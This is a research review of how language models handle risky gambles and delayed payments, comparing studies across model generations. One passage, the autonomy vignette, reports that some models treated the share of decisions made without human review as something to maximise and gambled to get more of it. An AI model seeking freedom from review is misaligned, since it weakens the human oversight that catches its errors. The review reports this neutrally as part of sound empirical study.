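These pairs can't isolate a single cause, because size, data and training may all change between generations. For instance, GPT-4o is a conversational model, while GPT-5.6 has had reasoning training. The Gemini pair also changes product tier, from Pro to the lighter Flash. Better arithmetic is probably not the main reason for the change, since most of the older models usually stated the expected value in their explanations even when they chose against it.

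### Claude Opus 5

Claude Opus 5 is the clearest exception among the leading models. On gambles without a story, it was only mildly risk averse, valuing the even chance of $400 or nothing at about $165, slightly less than Sonnet 5 did. The stories changed its choices much more. Nine of the thirteen made it more cautious than its baseline predicted, and in six it gave up more than a fifth of the gamble's expected value.

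The autonomy vignette had the largest effect. Its gamble gave the AI system an even chance of making 80 or 10 of every 100 decisions without human review, an average of 45. Opus 5's u was 0.44 below its baseline, so its certainty equivalent was barely above the worst outcome of 10. In one run, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over the gamble.

Calling this risk aversion assumes that the model wants more autonomy. In that run, Opus 5 calculated the expected value correctly, then wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight could catch its errors. Such explanations may not reveal the real cause of a choice, but a model that sees no benefit in extra autonomy has no reason to gamble for it, whatever its attitude to risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol treated the number of unreviewed decisions as something to maximise and chose the gamble over a guaranteed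 34.

Opus 5 was also less stable than its peers on the token game. Mikaelson and colleagues' text calls it "substantially more stable than the other models", but their own table shows the reverse. The figures in the table are spreads in tokens, so a smaller number means a steadier model:

| Model | Repeating the same prompt | Changing the order of options | Showing sure amounts together or separately |
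|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

These shifts are large compared with Opus 5's measured risk aversion over tokens. When it played for itself with no further consequence attached, its certainty equivalent was 9.10, only 0.4 below neutrality. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately changed its answer by more than three times that amount. Its caution in the autonomy vignette is far too large for such shifts to explain.

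Opus 5 is evidence against the idea that scale makes risk neutrality inevitable. Sonnet 5 was close to risk neutral in almost every situation, but Opus 5, which Anthropic positions as the more capable model of the same generation, was more cautious. Larger models may still tend to follow expected value more closely, as the full-size GPT models did on tokens. But something else must also affect whether a model acts on the expected value it has calculated, plausibly the developer's choices in later training.

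The seven-family comparison doesn't include an older Opus model, so it can't show whether Opus models have become more cautious. Fish and colleagues' results suggest little change. On small lotteries, Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 scored −0.033, −0.017, −0.053, −0.017 and −0.043, with no clear trend. On large lotteries, their scores ranged from −0.38 to −0.44. Opus 5 scored −0.43 on the large lotteries, only slightly more cautious than GPT-5.6 Sol at −0.39, so the two models differ much more in the vignettes than in lotteries over money.

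### Opus 5.5's refusals

Mikaelson and colleagues ran the same tests on Claude Opus 5.5 but excluded it from their analysis because so many requests ended in refusal. In the basic token game, all requests ended in refusal when the model was to choose for itself, and 69% did when it was to choose for a person. In the vignettes, 70% of requests about AI systems and 33% of those about people ended in refusal. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 requests.

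The paper's introduction describes this as "more extreme risk aversion", but a risk-averse model would take the sure amount, whereas a refusal selects neither option. When the choice is between a sure 15 tokens and a gamble worth 10 on average, a model that refuses gives up both, and its refusal doesn't show where it would have switched between them.

The refusals also don't seem to be caused by risk. In the autonomy vignette, 89% of requests ended in refusal when the prompt described the gamble first, but only 1% did when it described the sure option first, even though the decision was the same. Up to a third of requests failed even for some gambles presented without a story, and neither the expected value nor the spread explained which ones.

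Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the refusals to a safety filter that returns a code but no reason, and suspect that the wording triggered it. The filter may have stopped the exchange before Opus 5.5 made any choice, so counting refusals as choices of the sure option would attribute to the model a preference it may not have shown. Analysing only the answers that got through could also mislead, since the filter may have blocked some kinds of answer more often than others.

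## Are larger and newer models more patient?

Studies of models from 2023 and early 2024 found them less patient than people, while later studies report much lower discount rates. Some of this change is probably real, but some comes from how researchers asked the question and which people they compared the models with. There is no good evidence that larger models are more patient than smaller ones of the same generation.

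### Early models that wanted their money sooner

*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number of tokens later. The larger payment came one month to three years after the smaller one and included annual interest of 5% to 200%. For a three-year wait, it ranged from 1,157 to 27,000 tokens. Both payments were delayed, so a special preference for immediate payment could not affect the choice.

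The length of the wait affected how often GPT-3.5 chose the later payment, but the interest rate did not. It was no more likely to wait three years for 27,000 tokens than for 1,157. Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, meaning that timing comes first and the amount matters only if the dates are the same. When both payments fell on the same date, the amounts did affect GPT-3.5's choice, so it could compare them. A discount rate can't describe this preference, because raising the later payment never makes waiting more attractive.

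GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, but its discount rate was considerably higher than people's. Asking it to explain its decision made it more patient, though still less patient than people. Both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe future events without a special tense. Earlier research had linked such languages to more saving and long-term planning among their speakers.

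Ross and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by offering models a choice between $1,000 later and a smaller sum immediately. They analysed a model only if it valued the $1,000 less as the delay grew and preferred some money to none. Three of the nine models passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and all three discounted the future more steeply than people do. With the other six excluded, the experiment can't show whether patience rises with size.

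### A curve's shape and its steepness

Mazeika and colleagues tested a wider range of models and drew a more hopeful conclusion about how much models value the future. They asked each model to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount that the model valued as much as $1,000 now, then fitted the exponential and hyperbolic formulas to the resulting discount curve.

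The hyperbolic formula fitted GPT-4o's curve closely, and the exponential formula fitted it poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved as MMLU scores rose, while the exponential fit got worse. Lower noise in the more capable models can't easily explain both trends, because it should improve the correct formula's fit without worsening the other's. So more capable models probably have more hyperbolic curves, as people do.

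Mazeika and colleagues infer that these models "place considerable weight on future value", but that doesn't follow, because the fit measures the curve's shape, not its steepness. In the hyperbolic formula V = A/(1 + kD), the steepness depends on k. With the delay D in months, $1,000 in five years is worth $625 today if k is 0.01 and about $16 if k is 1. Both choosers fit the formula perfectly, but the second gives the future payment very little weight. An exponential chooser with a rate of 1% a month would value the same payment at $549, far more than the second hyperbolic chooser would.

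The inference has some basis, since the hyperbolic formula gives more weight to the distant future than the exponential one when the two match at a short delay. But if they match at a long delay, the hyperbolic formula gives less weight to rewards at shorter delays. Suppose both formulas give $1,000 in five years a present value of $250. For $1,000 in one year, the hyperbolic formula then gives $625 and the exponential one $758. Finding out whether capable models are more patient would require comparing their values of k, but the paper reports only how well the formulas fit.

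The comparison also excludes models whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve. A model that ignored amounts, as GPT-3.5 did in Goli and Singh's experiment, would have no point of indifference and would probably be excluded. The comparison may therefore miss some of the least patient models.

### Twenty-seven questions designed for people

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which psychologists developed to measure impatience in people. It has 27 choices, such as $55 now or $75 in 61 days, and gives a hyperbolic discount rate per day. The results were:

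| Respondent | Discount rate k, per day | Answers consistent with that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% |

The human figure comes from an earlier study that compared heroin patients with a control group. At the controls' rate of 0.013 a day, $100 in 30 days is worth 100 / (1 + 0.013 × 30) ≈ $72 today. At the models' rate of 0.0016, it is worth about $95, so the models look much more patient. But they are patient only compared with the people who took the test, since 0.0016 a day is still about 58% a year in simple interest, and someone with that rate would turn down almost any ordinary investment.

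Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the models' rates as three to eight times lower than the controls'. The threefold figure appears to come from Qwen3-4B when it was prompted to play a heroin user, which raised its rate to 0.0041. Without that instruction, the models' rates are five to eight times lower.

Three different models have exactly the same measured discount rate, which is unsurprising because the questionnaire can't distinguish rates finely. Its 27 questions use only nine discount rates, three questions at each, as *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* explains. A chooser who takes the immediate payment at one rate and the later payment at the next has a discount rate somewhere between the two. *Selective impairment and a positive recognition bias of the facial emotion recognition* describes the usual solution, which is to assign the geometric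 midpoint of the two rates.

A score of 0.0016 is the geometric midpoint of two neighbouring rates on the questionnaire, 0.0010 and 0.0025, so it covers any rate from about 37% to 91% a year. The rates of Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude could differ by a factor of more than two and still get the same score. Qwen3-4B's 0.0025 isn't one of these midpoints, so the scoring may have differed slightly from the usual method, but its difference from Qwen3-8B could still come from a few answers.

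A second test of the two Qwen models gave very different results. The researchers kept each question's immediate payment and delay but varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model's answer changed. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 26 of the 27 questions, and its median discount rate was 0.018, about seven times its questionnaire score and higher than the human controls' rate. The same model can therefore look more or less patient than people, depending on the amounts offered.

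The two tests also give opposite results for size. On the questionnaire, the larger Qwen3-8B was more patient than Qwen3-4B. In the search for switching points, it appeared less patient, with a median rate of 0.057, about three times that of Qwen3-4B. But that median covers only the eight questions on which the researchers found a switching point for Qwen3-8B. On the other questions, the model may have insisted on the money now or been willing to wait for almost no extra money, so the median is a poor guide to its overall patience.

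### Sixteen models choosing for a user

The best evidence on newer models comes from *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), because it gave the same questions to 16 models released between 2024 and 2025. The prompt asked the model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and to explain its choice. The one-month offers rose from $100.10 to $105 in ten-cent steps, and the five-year offers from $111 to $250 in one-dollar steps. *EconEvals* asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time.

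Each model's estimated discount rate is the annual interest rate that best explains its choices. At a 5% rate, compounded continuously, $100 now is worth the same as 100 × exp(0.05) ≈ $105.13 in a year. A model that applied this rate perfectly would take the $100 now if the later offer were below $105.13 and wait if it were above. The reliability score measures how closely a model's choices match this pattern at its best-fitting rate, where 1 is perfect consistency and 0.5 is random choice.

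| Model | All four delays | One month | One year | Five years | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 12.1% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7.5% | 8.4% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.8% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
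| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 12.4% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
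| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 | 5.9% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 0.88 |

Fish, Shephard and colleagues also checked whether the models could apply an interest rate when the prompt stated one. They told the model which rate the user wanted, from 1% to 20%, and offered sums just above and below the point of indifference. The 15 models they tested chose correctly at least 94% of the time. So the models' different rates in the main experiment probably don't come from an inability to do the calculation. This doesn't show that the models apply any particular rate when the prompt doesn't state one.

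Adding a name for the user made little difference. Across six models and 36 names, the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the implied rate. Only Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed between any groups, averaging 13.0% for women's names and 12.3% for men's.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

Claude Sonnet shows the clearest change. The implied rate fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reliability rose from 0.80 to 0.91. The older model needed about $110 in a year to give up $100 now, and the newer one needed about $106. For a five-year wait, the amounts were about $188 and $157. Extended reasoning can't explain the difference because neither model used it. Almost all of the fall in the overall rate had happened by Claude Sonnet 4.

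Other product lines don't show a steady decline. Google's Pro models fell from 7.4% to 5.4%, then rose to 11.3% with Gemini 3 Pro, the newest. OpenAI's full-size models fell from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 4.1% for GPT-4.1, then rose to 4.9% for GPT-5. Fish, Shephard and colleagues report that reliability rises with release date, but they don't claim the same for patience.

The median rate was 7.4% for the three models released in 2024 and 5.4% for the thirteen released in 2025. The gap was largest for the one-month delay, where the medians were 12.4% and 6.6%, and almost disappeared for the five-year delay, at 6.0% and 5.6%. Because these are annual rates, the one-month gap amounts to only about 50 cents. The older models typically switched to the later payment at $101.04 and the newer ones at $100.55.

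All three 2024 models and Claude Sonnet 4 switched within a few cents of $101 on the one-month question. This could reflect a monthly interest rate of 1%, or simply a reluctance to wait for less than an extra dollar. Either way, much of the apparent gain in patience comes from newer models accepting a premium of less than a dollar on $100.

Gemini 3 Pro's results show how a small fixed charge for waiting can look like a very high discount rate. Its implied rate was 24.8% for one month but 12.4% for six months. Hyperbolic discounting can't explain this drop, since a hyperbolic chooser with the same one-month rate would still have a rate of 23.6% at six months. A 10% discount rate plus a fixed charge of $1.25 would produce both rates. In one of its 20 answers to the largest one-month offer, $105, Gemini 3 Pro turned it down partly because the difference was "only $5" and the user would have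 to keep track of the payment. Fish, Shephard and colleagues also suggest that the cost of switching to a later payment could explain why rates tend to be highest for one month.

*EconEvals* also doesn't suggest that larger models are more patient. GPT-5 was less patient than GPT-5 mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was less patient than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the Claude 4.5 models, the large Opus and the small Haiku were about equally patient, and the mid-sized Sonnet was less patient than both. The developers don't publish these models' parameter counts, and the models in each group may differ in training as well as size. But if size had a strong effect on patience, it would probably be visible here.

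### Why the studies don't add up to one trend

GPT-4 looked very impatient in 2023, while GPT-4o's implied rate was only 6.7% in *EconEvals*. These results don't establish a large increase in patience, because the prompts differed. Goli and Singh mostly offered the model tokens and told it to act as a survey participant, while Fish, Shephard and colleagues used dollars and had the model choose for a user. The newer prompt also asked for an explanation, which had made GPT-4 more patient in the earlier study. No one has given the 2023 models and the newer ones the same questions.

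Telling a model to act as a survey participant may also lead it to imitate an ordinary person's impatience. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports one model's explanation that it answered a similar set of questions by estimating a discount rate common in human experiments. This explanation may not describe how the model actually chose, but it is a reason not to treat the answers to the two prompts as measures of the same thing.

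The human benchmark changed too. In the studies that Goli and Singh used for comparison, people's discount rates were all below 100% a year. The questionnaire's control group had a rate of 0.013 a day, or about 475% a year in simple interest. A model with a rate of 150% a year would be less patient than people by the first benchmark but more patient by the second. The result could therefore have changed from "less patient than humans" to "more patient than humans" without any change in the models.

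Results differ widely between studies even for the same product line. Claude's questionnaire score implies that it would accept no less than $104.80 in 30 days in place of $100 now. In *EconEvals*, where the one-month offers went up to $105, every Claude model accepted about $101.02 or less. The studies may have used different versions of Claude, but no version in *EconEvals* came close to the questionnaire's rate. The amounts offered, or having the model choose for someone else, probably had a large effect.

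Patience in one setting also needn't carry over to another. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models how much compensation a user should accept for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. They asked about users in 193 countries and offered between $1 and $25. For users in Europe, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average, $20.70, compared with $6.30 for GLM-5.2. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 had a fairly low discount rate in *EconEvals*. The two results are compatible because a delayed appointment takes up the user's time, whereas someone waiting for a payment can do other things.

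The prompt's wording greatly affected some of these models' answers. Mistral Large 3's average for each continent was between $9 and $18 under two versions of the prompt, but under a third it gave the maximum of $25 for every country. The answers from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro varied much less. *Sparks of Rationality* raises a more basic problem for dated payments, since most of the models it tested did not consistently become more willing to wait as the premium rose or the delay shortened.

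The main evidence for a trend is therefore *EconEvals*, which shows that discount rates fell modestly between 2024 and 2025, mostly at short delays. Gemini 3 Pro is a clear exception. The newest models in the paper date from November 2025, so it can't show whether the fall continued in 2026.

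## Do preference training and reasoning training change patience?

The ideal test would offer one model the same payments at different dates before and after a single stage of training. No published study appears to have done this for preference training, although the Olmo 3 models would allow it, as they allowed a similar test with gambles. For reasoning training, the evidence comes from one closely matched set of models and a few experiments that switch written reasoning on and off. Reasoning does not consistently raise or lower patience in any of this work.

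In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) suspect that preference training makes models impatient. Users tend to like an assistant that gives a satisfactory answer straight away, without many follow-up questions, so training on their judgments may reward models for answering quickly. Cook and colleagues did not compare any model before and after preference training, and that habit needn't carry over to choices about money.

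### Holding out for a better job

Cook and colleagues measured patience with a job-search problem that the economist John McCall introduced in 1970. An unemployed worker receives a benefit and one wage offer each day. The worker can accept the offer and earn that wage every day from then on, or refuse it and wait for the next day's offer. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage. The lowest wage the worker would accept, called the reservation wage, therefore implies a discount factor β, the value today of a dollar received tomorrow.

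Suppose the benefit is $50 and each day's offer is equally likely to be $100 or $200. A risk-neutral worker is indifferent about accepting $100 when

100/(1−β) = 50 + β × [0.5 × 100/(1−β) + 0.5 × 200/(1−β)]

The left side is the value of earning $100 every day. The right side is today's benefit plus the discounted value of tomorrow's offer. The two sides are equal when β = 0.5, so a worker with a higher β refuses the $100 and one with a lower β accepts it.

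The closely matched models are Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi 4 and two reasoning versions of it. One of these, Reasoning Plus, was also trained with reinforcement learning to improve its mathematics. Cook and colleagues call Phi 4 a base model, but it already follows instructions, so it is a conversational model in the sense used here.

They gave each model a range of wage offers and looked for the wage at which it switched from refusing to accepting, allowing for occasional slips. They also retold the problem as the sale of a good in a market and the sale of a financial asset that pays dividends. Their regression implies the following average values of β when the benefit is below the mean offer and the other settings are average:

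| Model | Financial asset | Market good | Job search | Usable estimates of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 700 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 324 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 273 |

Phi 4 looks more patient than both of its reasoning versions in the story about selling an asset, and less patient than both in the story about looking for a job. For nearly every model, estimates within a single story had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3, as large as most gaps between models in the table.

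The reasoning versions also produced a usable estimate less than half as often as Phi 4 did. Estimates were unusable when a model had no clear switching point or when its reservation wage was below the benefit, which no discount factor can justify. Reasoning training therefore seems to have made Phi 4's choices in this task less orderly, although it usually makes choices between gambles more orderly.

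### Is the job-search task measuring patience?

The estimates of β are low enough to suggest that they measure something other than patience. Model averages ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. Because the job-search story pays wages by the day, even a β of 0.8 would make $100 in ten days worth only about $11 today. By contrast, the models in *EconEvals* discounted dated payments by 4% to 11% a year.

The job-search prompt also told the model to maximise its lifetime income and stated the chance of dying each day. A model that followed this instruction would discount the future only for the chance of death, so its β would be 1. A low estimate of β is therefore more likely to reflect a failure to work out how long to keep searching than a preference for early money.

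The models' response to the chance of death supports this reading. A higher chance should lower the reservation wage, because the worker has less time to enjoy a better job. It had no significant effect in seven of the eight models, and in the eighth, OLMo 2, it was associated with a higher reservation wage. The models did respond to the average wage on offer. The chance of death may have varied too little to matter, or the models may have used a rule of thumb based on the typical offer.

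Cook and colleagues found more stable preferences in a one-shot game where the model divides money with another player. A single answer gives a direct estimate of how much the model dislikes inequality, and their formula can fit almost any answer. In the job search, the right answer depends on all the offers that might come later, so any mistake in valuing them shows up as a change in patience.

Risk aversion can look like impatience too, because refusing a job is a gamble and the estimates assume the worker is risk-neutral. If the worker in the example valued each day's income at its square root, the dividing line would rise from 0.5 to about 0.59. A worker with a β of 0.55 would then accept the $100, and the risk-neutral formula would wrongly put β below 0.5. Cook and colleagues changed Phi 4's estimated patience by shifting its internal activity along a direction associated with risk tolerance,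 but the same method did not work on Google's Gemma 3.

### Switching written reasoning on and off

Dated payments avoid many of these problems. *Sparks of Rationality* offered a payment of $25, $55 or $85 after 7 to 180 days, or a smaller one today. A second set of questions ranged from $6 or $7 to $40 or $57, with the two payments two to six weeks apart. The models included Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each with thinking on and off, and the reasoning and conversational versions of Olmo 3. The chance of choosing the later payment was fitted as

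P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

where σ is the logistic function and the premium is the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the earlier one. Discounting requires b₁ to be negative and b₂ to be positive, so that a longer wait needs a larger premium to keep the model indifferent.

Most of the models did not show this pattern, including several with thinking on. Qwen3-4B with thinking on showed the opposite pattern, requiring a smaller premium for longer waits. In the same mode, it had followed expected value closely when choosing between gambles. Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern most clearly, with thinking on and off, although it required different premiums in the two modes.

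The questions were poorly suited to measuring patient models. In the first set, someone with a discount rate of 10% a year would prefer the earlier payment for at most three of the 42 amounts. In the second, every later payment offered at least 145% a year in simple interest. A model as patient as those in *EconEvals* would wait almost every time, so the fitted curve would depend on a few stray answers. This could explain some of the missing patterns, but probably not Qwen3-4B's, since it seems to have taken the earlier payment often enough to produce a clear point of indifference.

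In other experiments, the effect of written reasoning on patience also varies in direction. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that a chain of thought strengthened the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's preference for immediate payment but made the 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Goli and Singh found that asking GPT-4 to explain its decision made it more patient.

### Following an instruction to be patient

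Reasoning may have a clearer effect on whether a model adjusts its patience when prompted to. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* tested this on twelve models. Each model saw eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and gave the number of the first one where it would take the later payment. The study converted these answers into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95. Its "manipulability" score is a model's average discount factor when prompted to be future-oriented minus its average when prompted to be present-oriented. The highest possible score is therefore 0.33.

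Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 mini, which the study classes as reasoning models, came close to that score. GPT-4o discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented. Grok 3 is larger than Grok 3 mini but gave the same answer in every trial, so Grok 3 mini's success can't be due to size.

The answer format may explain much of the gap. Models had to reply with only a number, so a conversational model could not work through the list in writing first. Even the prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking told models not to show the steps. The scale is also easy to misread, because a lower number means more patience. A model that associated "future-oriented" with a higher number would make GPT-4o's mistake without ignoring the instruction.

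The study provides only limited evidence of the reasoning models' own patience. When prompted to act as an AI, both chose as if they were future-oriented. But the highest discount factor the list can record is 0.95, which corresponds to taking 20 cents in four weeks over 19 cents now. That is simple interest of about 68% a year, so models with annual discount rates of 5% and 50% would get the same score.

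### Why calculation settles a gamble but not a delay

A model can calculate a gamble's expected value from the prompt alone, but to compare two dated payments it also needs an interest rate, which the prompt leaves out. Suppose the choice is between $100 today and $108 in a year. At an interest rate of 5%, the later payment is worth 108/1.05 ≈ $102.86 today, so the model should wait. At 10%, it is worth about $98.18, so the model should take the $100 now.

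A model that reasons carefully still has to choose a discount rate. It could use the return on a savings account, the cost of credit card debt or a figure from experiments on people, and these can lead to opposite choices. Better reasoning could make a model apply its chosen rate more accurately without making it more patient.

Expected value also rests on an assumption, that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, so the contrast isn't absolute. A model could make an equally simple assumption about time, that later dollars are worth as much as earlier ones, and always wait for the larger sum. Models don't do this consistently, perhaps because the textbook formula for present value in their training text includes an interest rate.

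Models do much better when the prompt supplies the missing information, as when *EconEvals* stated the user's interest rate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' deadline test also has a definite answer, because only the earlier payment can arrive in time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, o3 and the Claude models answered correctly 95–100% of the time, although the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer time horizons.

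When the prompt doesn't say how much waiting is worth, models seem to base their valuations on different things. A study by He and colleagues found that average local income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries in how DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 valued an hour's delay, but much less for the other three models. Scores from a study of human patience explained less than 30% of the variation for every model.

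However, a missing price can't explain every error. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and Goethals (2025) asked models to trade a user's comfort for money. Models sometimes accepted €1 for a ten-hour wait, which implies a very low value for the user's time. But they sometimes refused €1,000 for a wait of zero minutes, which is wrong whatever the user's time is worth. Qwen3-4B's backwards response to delay is similarly wrong at any positive interest rate, because a longer wait requires a larger premium.

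## Are newer models recalling the textbook answer, calculating it, or following a rule?

The move toward expected value has three likely explanations: newer models may recall the textbook answers to experiments described in their training data, be better at arithmetic, or act more consistently on an expected value once they have calculated it. When a gamble comes with a story, the evidence favours the third explanation, because most older models calculated the expected value correctly and then chose against it. Weak arithmetic probably mattered more when early models had to answer without writing out their working. Recall may shape the answers to famous puzzles.

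### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Unfamiliar gambles | Calculations in the reply | Adding a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of known answers | Newer models lose their advantage | Not needed to reach the answer | Matters if it makes the problem harder to recognise |
| Better arithmetic | Newer models keep their advantage, mostly on hard sums | Older models leave them out or get them wrong | Matters little if the sum stays the same |
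| Acting on one calculation | Newer models keep their advantage | Older models get them right but choose against them | Changes older models' choices much more than newer ones' |

Recall here means remembering a particular problem and its answer. A model that learned the formula from a textbook and applies it to new numbers is calculating. Recall can't explain all of the results, since leading reasoning models stayed close to risk neutral on Ge and colleagues' randomly drawn payoff histories, which almost certainly don't appear in any training text.

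### Older models that calculated correctly and chose otherwise

Mikaelson and colleagues looked for the cause in the written replies of their older and newer models from seven families. They used the realistic stories and the version of the token game in which tokens were worth money, because consistency had changed most there. They collected all 13,538 choices that went against expected value and a sample of those that followed it.

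Two language models from developers outside the seven families then coded each reply. These judges received the question, the reply, the choice and the gamble's expected value, but not the name of the model that wrote the reply. The researchers used a category only if the two judges agreed substantially, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.61. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A third model helped settle disagreements.

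Eleven of the fourteen models, including five of the seven older ones, stated an expected value in at least 93% of the choices where they went against it. Miscalculation accounted for at most 5% of any model's deviations, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 deviated more often because they gave the story more weight than the numbers than because they miscalculated, and they did so more often than any of their successors.

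When models did follow expected value, newer ones were also more likely to ignore the scenario and treat a question about crops or medical treatment as a question about two numbers. The share of these replies that ignored the scenario rose in all seven families. It rose most in the GPT family, from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that models did not become more consistent by learning to compute expected value. This fits most of the families but is less secure for GPT. When GPT-4o chose against expected value, it stated an expected value only 52% of the time, and the share of all replies that stated one rose from 54% in GPT-4o to 94% in GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 therefore calculates expected value more often and also acts on the result more often. When Llama 3.3 chose against expected value, it stated one only 31% of the time. Both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have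 been able to calculate the values they didn't write down.

Newer models don't always just average the numbers in the prompt, either. In 82 replies, mostly about the pension fund, a model calculated a quantity more specific to the problem, such as the fund's expected value after ten years of compound returns. Newer models wrote 73 of these replies. They still chose by calculation, but they had to decide which calculation suited the question.

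Models can also fail to act on their own calculations in tasks other than simple gambles. *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, a 2025 paper, describes a "knowing-doing gap" in Google's Gemma 2 27B. The researchers had the model compute the scores that a standard algorithm uses to choose between options with uncertain payoffs, then checked separately whether it acted on them.

If following a rule makes a model's choices steady, rules other than expected value should do so too. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with stories in which models were risk averse. In some stories, the low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a regulator seizing a bank. In others, it was a smaller quantity, such as less revenue. Choices were equally far from expected value in both kinds of story, but changing the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 0.01 to 0.06 of the gamble's range when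 there was a stated consequence, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 when there wasn't.

They tentatively suggest that a stated threshold gives the model one obvious rule to follow, to avoid crossing it. There were only three cases of each kind, so this is suggestive at best, but it does mean that steady choices alone aren't evidence of expected-value maximisation.

### Making the calculation easier

The token game has no story to distract from the numbers, so it is a better test of whether difficulty with calculation kept early models from being risk neutral. If so, a format that makes calculation easier should bring them closer to neutrality. The early GPT models did come closer when they explained their reasoning first or saw all the sure amounts together.

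Mikaelson and colleagues argue that calculation could explain both risk neutrality and stable answers across question formats. A model that judges a gamble without calculating may be swayed by the wording, but a 50% chance of 20 has an expected value of 10 however the question is worded. Once a model calculates reliably in every format, its answers should settle on the expected value regardless of format, as GPT-5.6's did.

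The result for written explanations supports this argument better than the result for showing the amounts together. Listing the sure amounts doesn't make it easier to halve 20, but it does show the model that the offers run from 5 to 15, with a midpoint of 10. A model that switched near the middle of the list would look risk neutral without calculating anything. Mikaelson and colleagues also chose to highlight these two features of the format because one version of each was consistently closer to neutrality, so neither result tests a prediction on new data.

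Listing gambles together doesn't always help, either. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, Kimi K2.5 took 94.3% of the gambles with the higher expected value when it saw them one at a time, but 81.9% when one prompt listed them all. It also took fewer of the gambles with the lower expected value, down from 10.0% to 1.7%, so the list made it more cautious but not more accurate overall.

The format test and the coded replies are compatible. Early GPT models may have needed to write out the calculation to use it, while several other older models wrote it out and then gave the story more weight than the calculation.

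### Do the written reasons cause the choices?

What models wrote in the coded replies may not explain their choices. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models deciding whether to use a software tool. Using a simple probe of a model's internal activity, they could predict the decision with high confidence before the model gave its answer, and in some cases before it wrote any reasoning.

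The researchers then altered the internal activity associated with the decision, which reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. Choosing a tool differs from choosing a gamble, but an older model's remarks about patients or farmers could likewise be a justification for a choice that had some other cause.

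Both the models' choices and their written replies are evidence for a stronger rule. In four of the seven families, stories almost stopped affecting the choices. The explanation of why the older models departed from expected value relies on the coded replies and is less certain.

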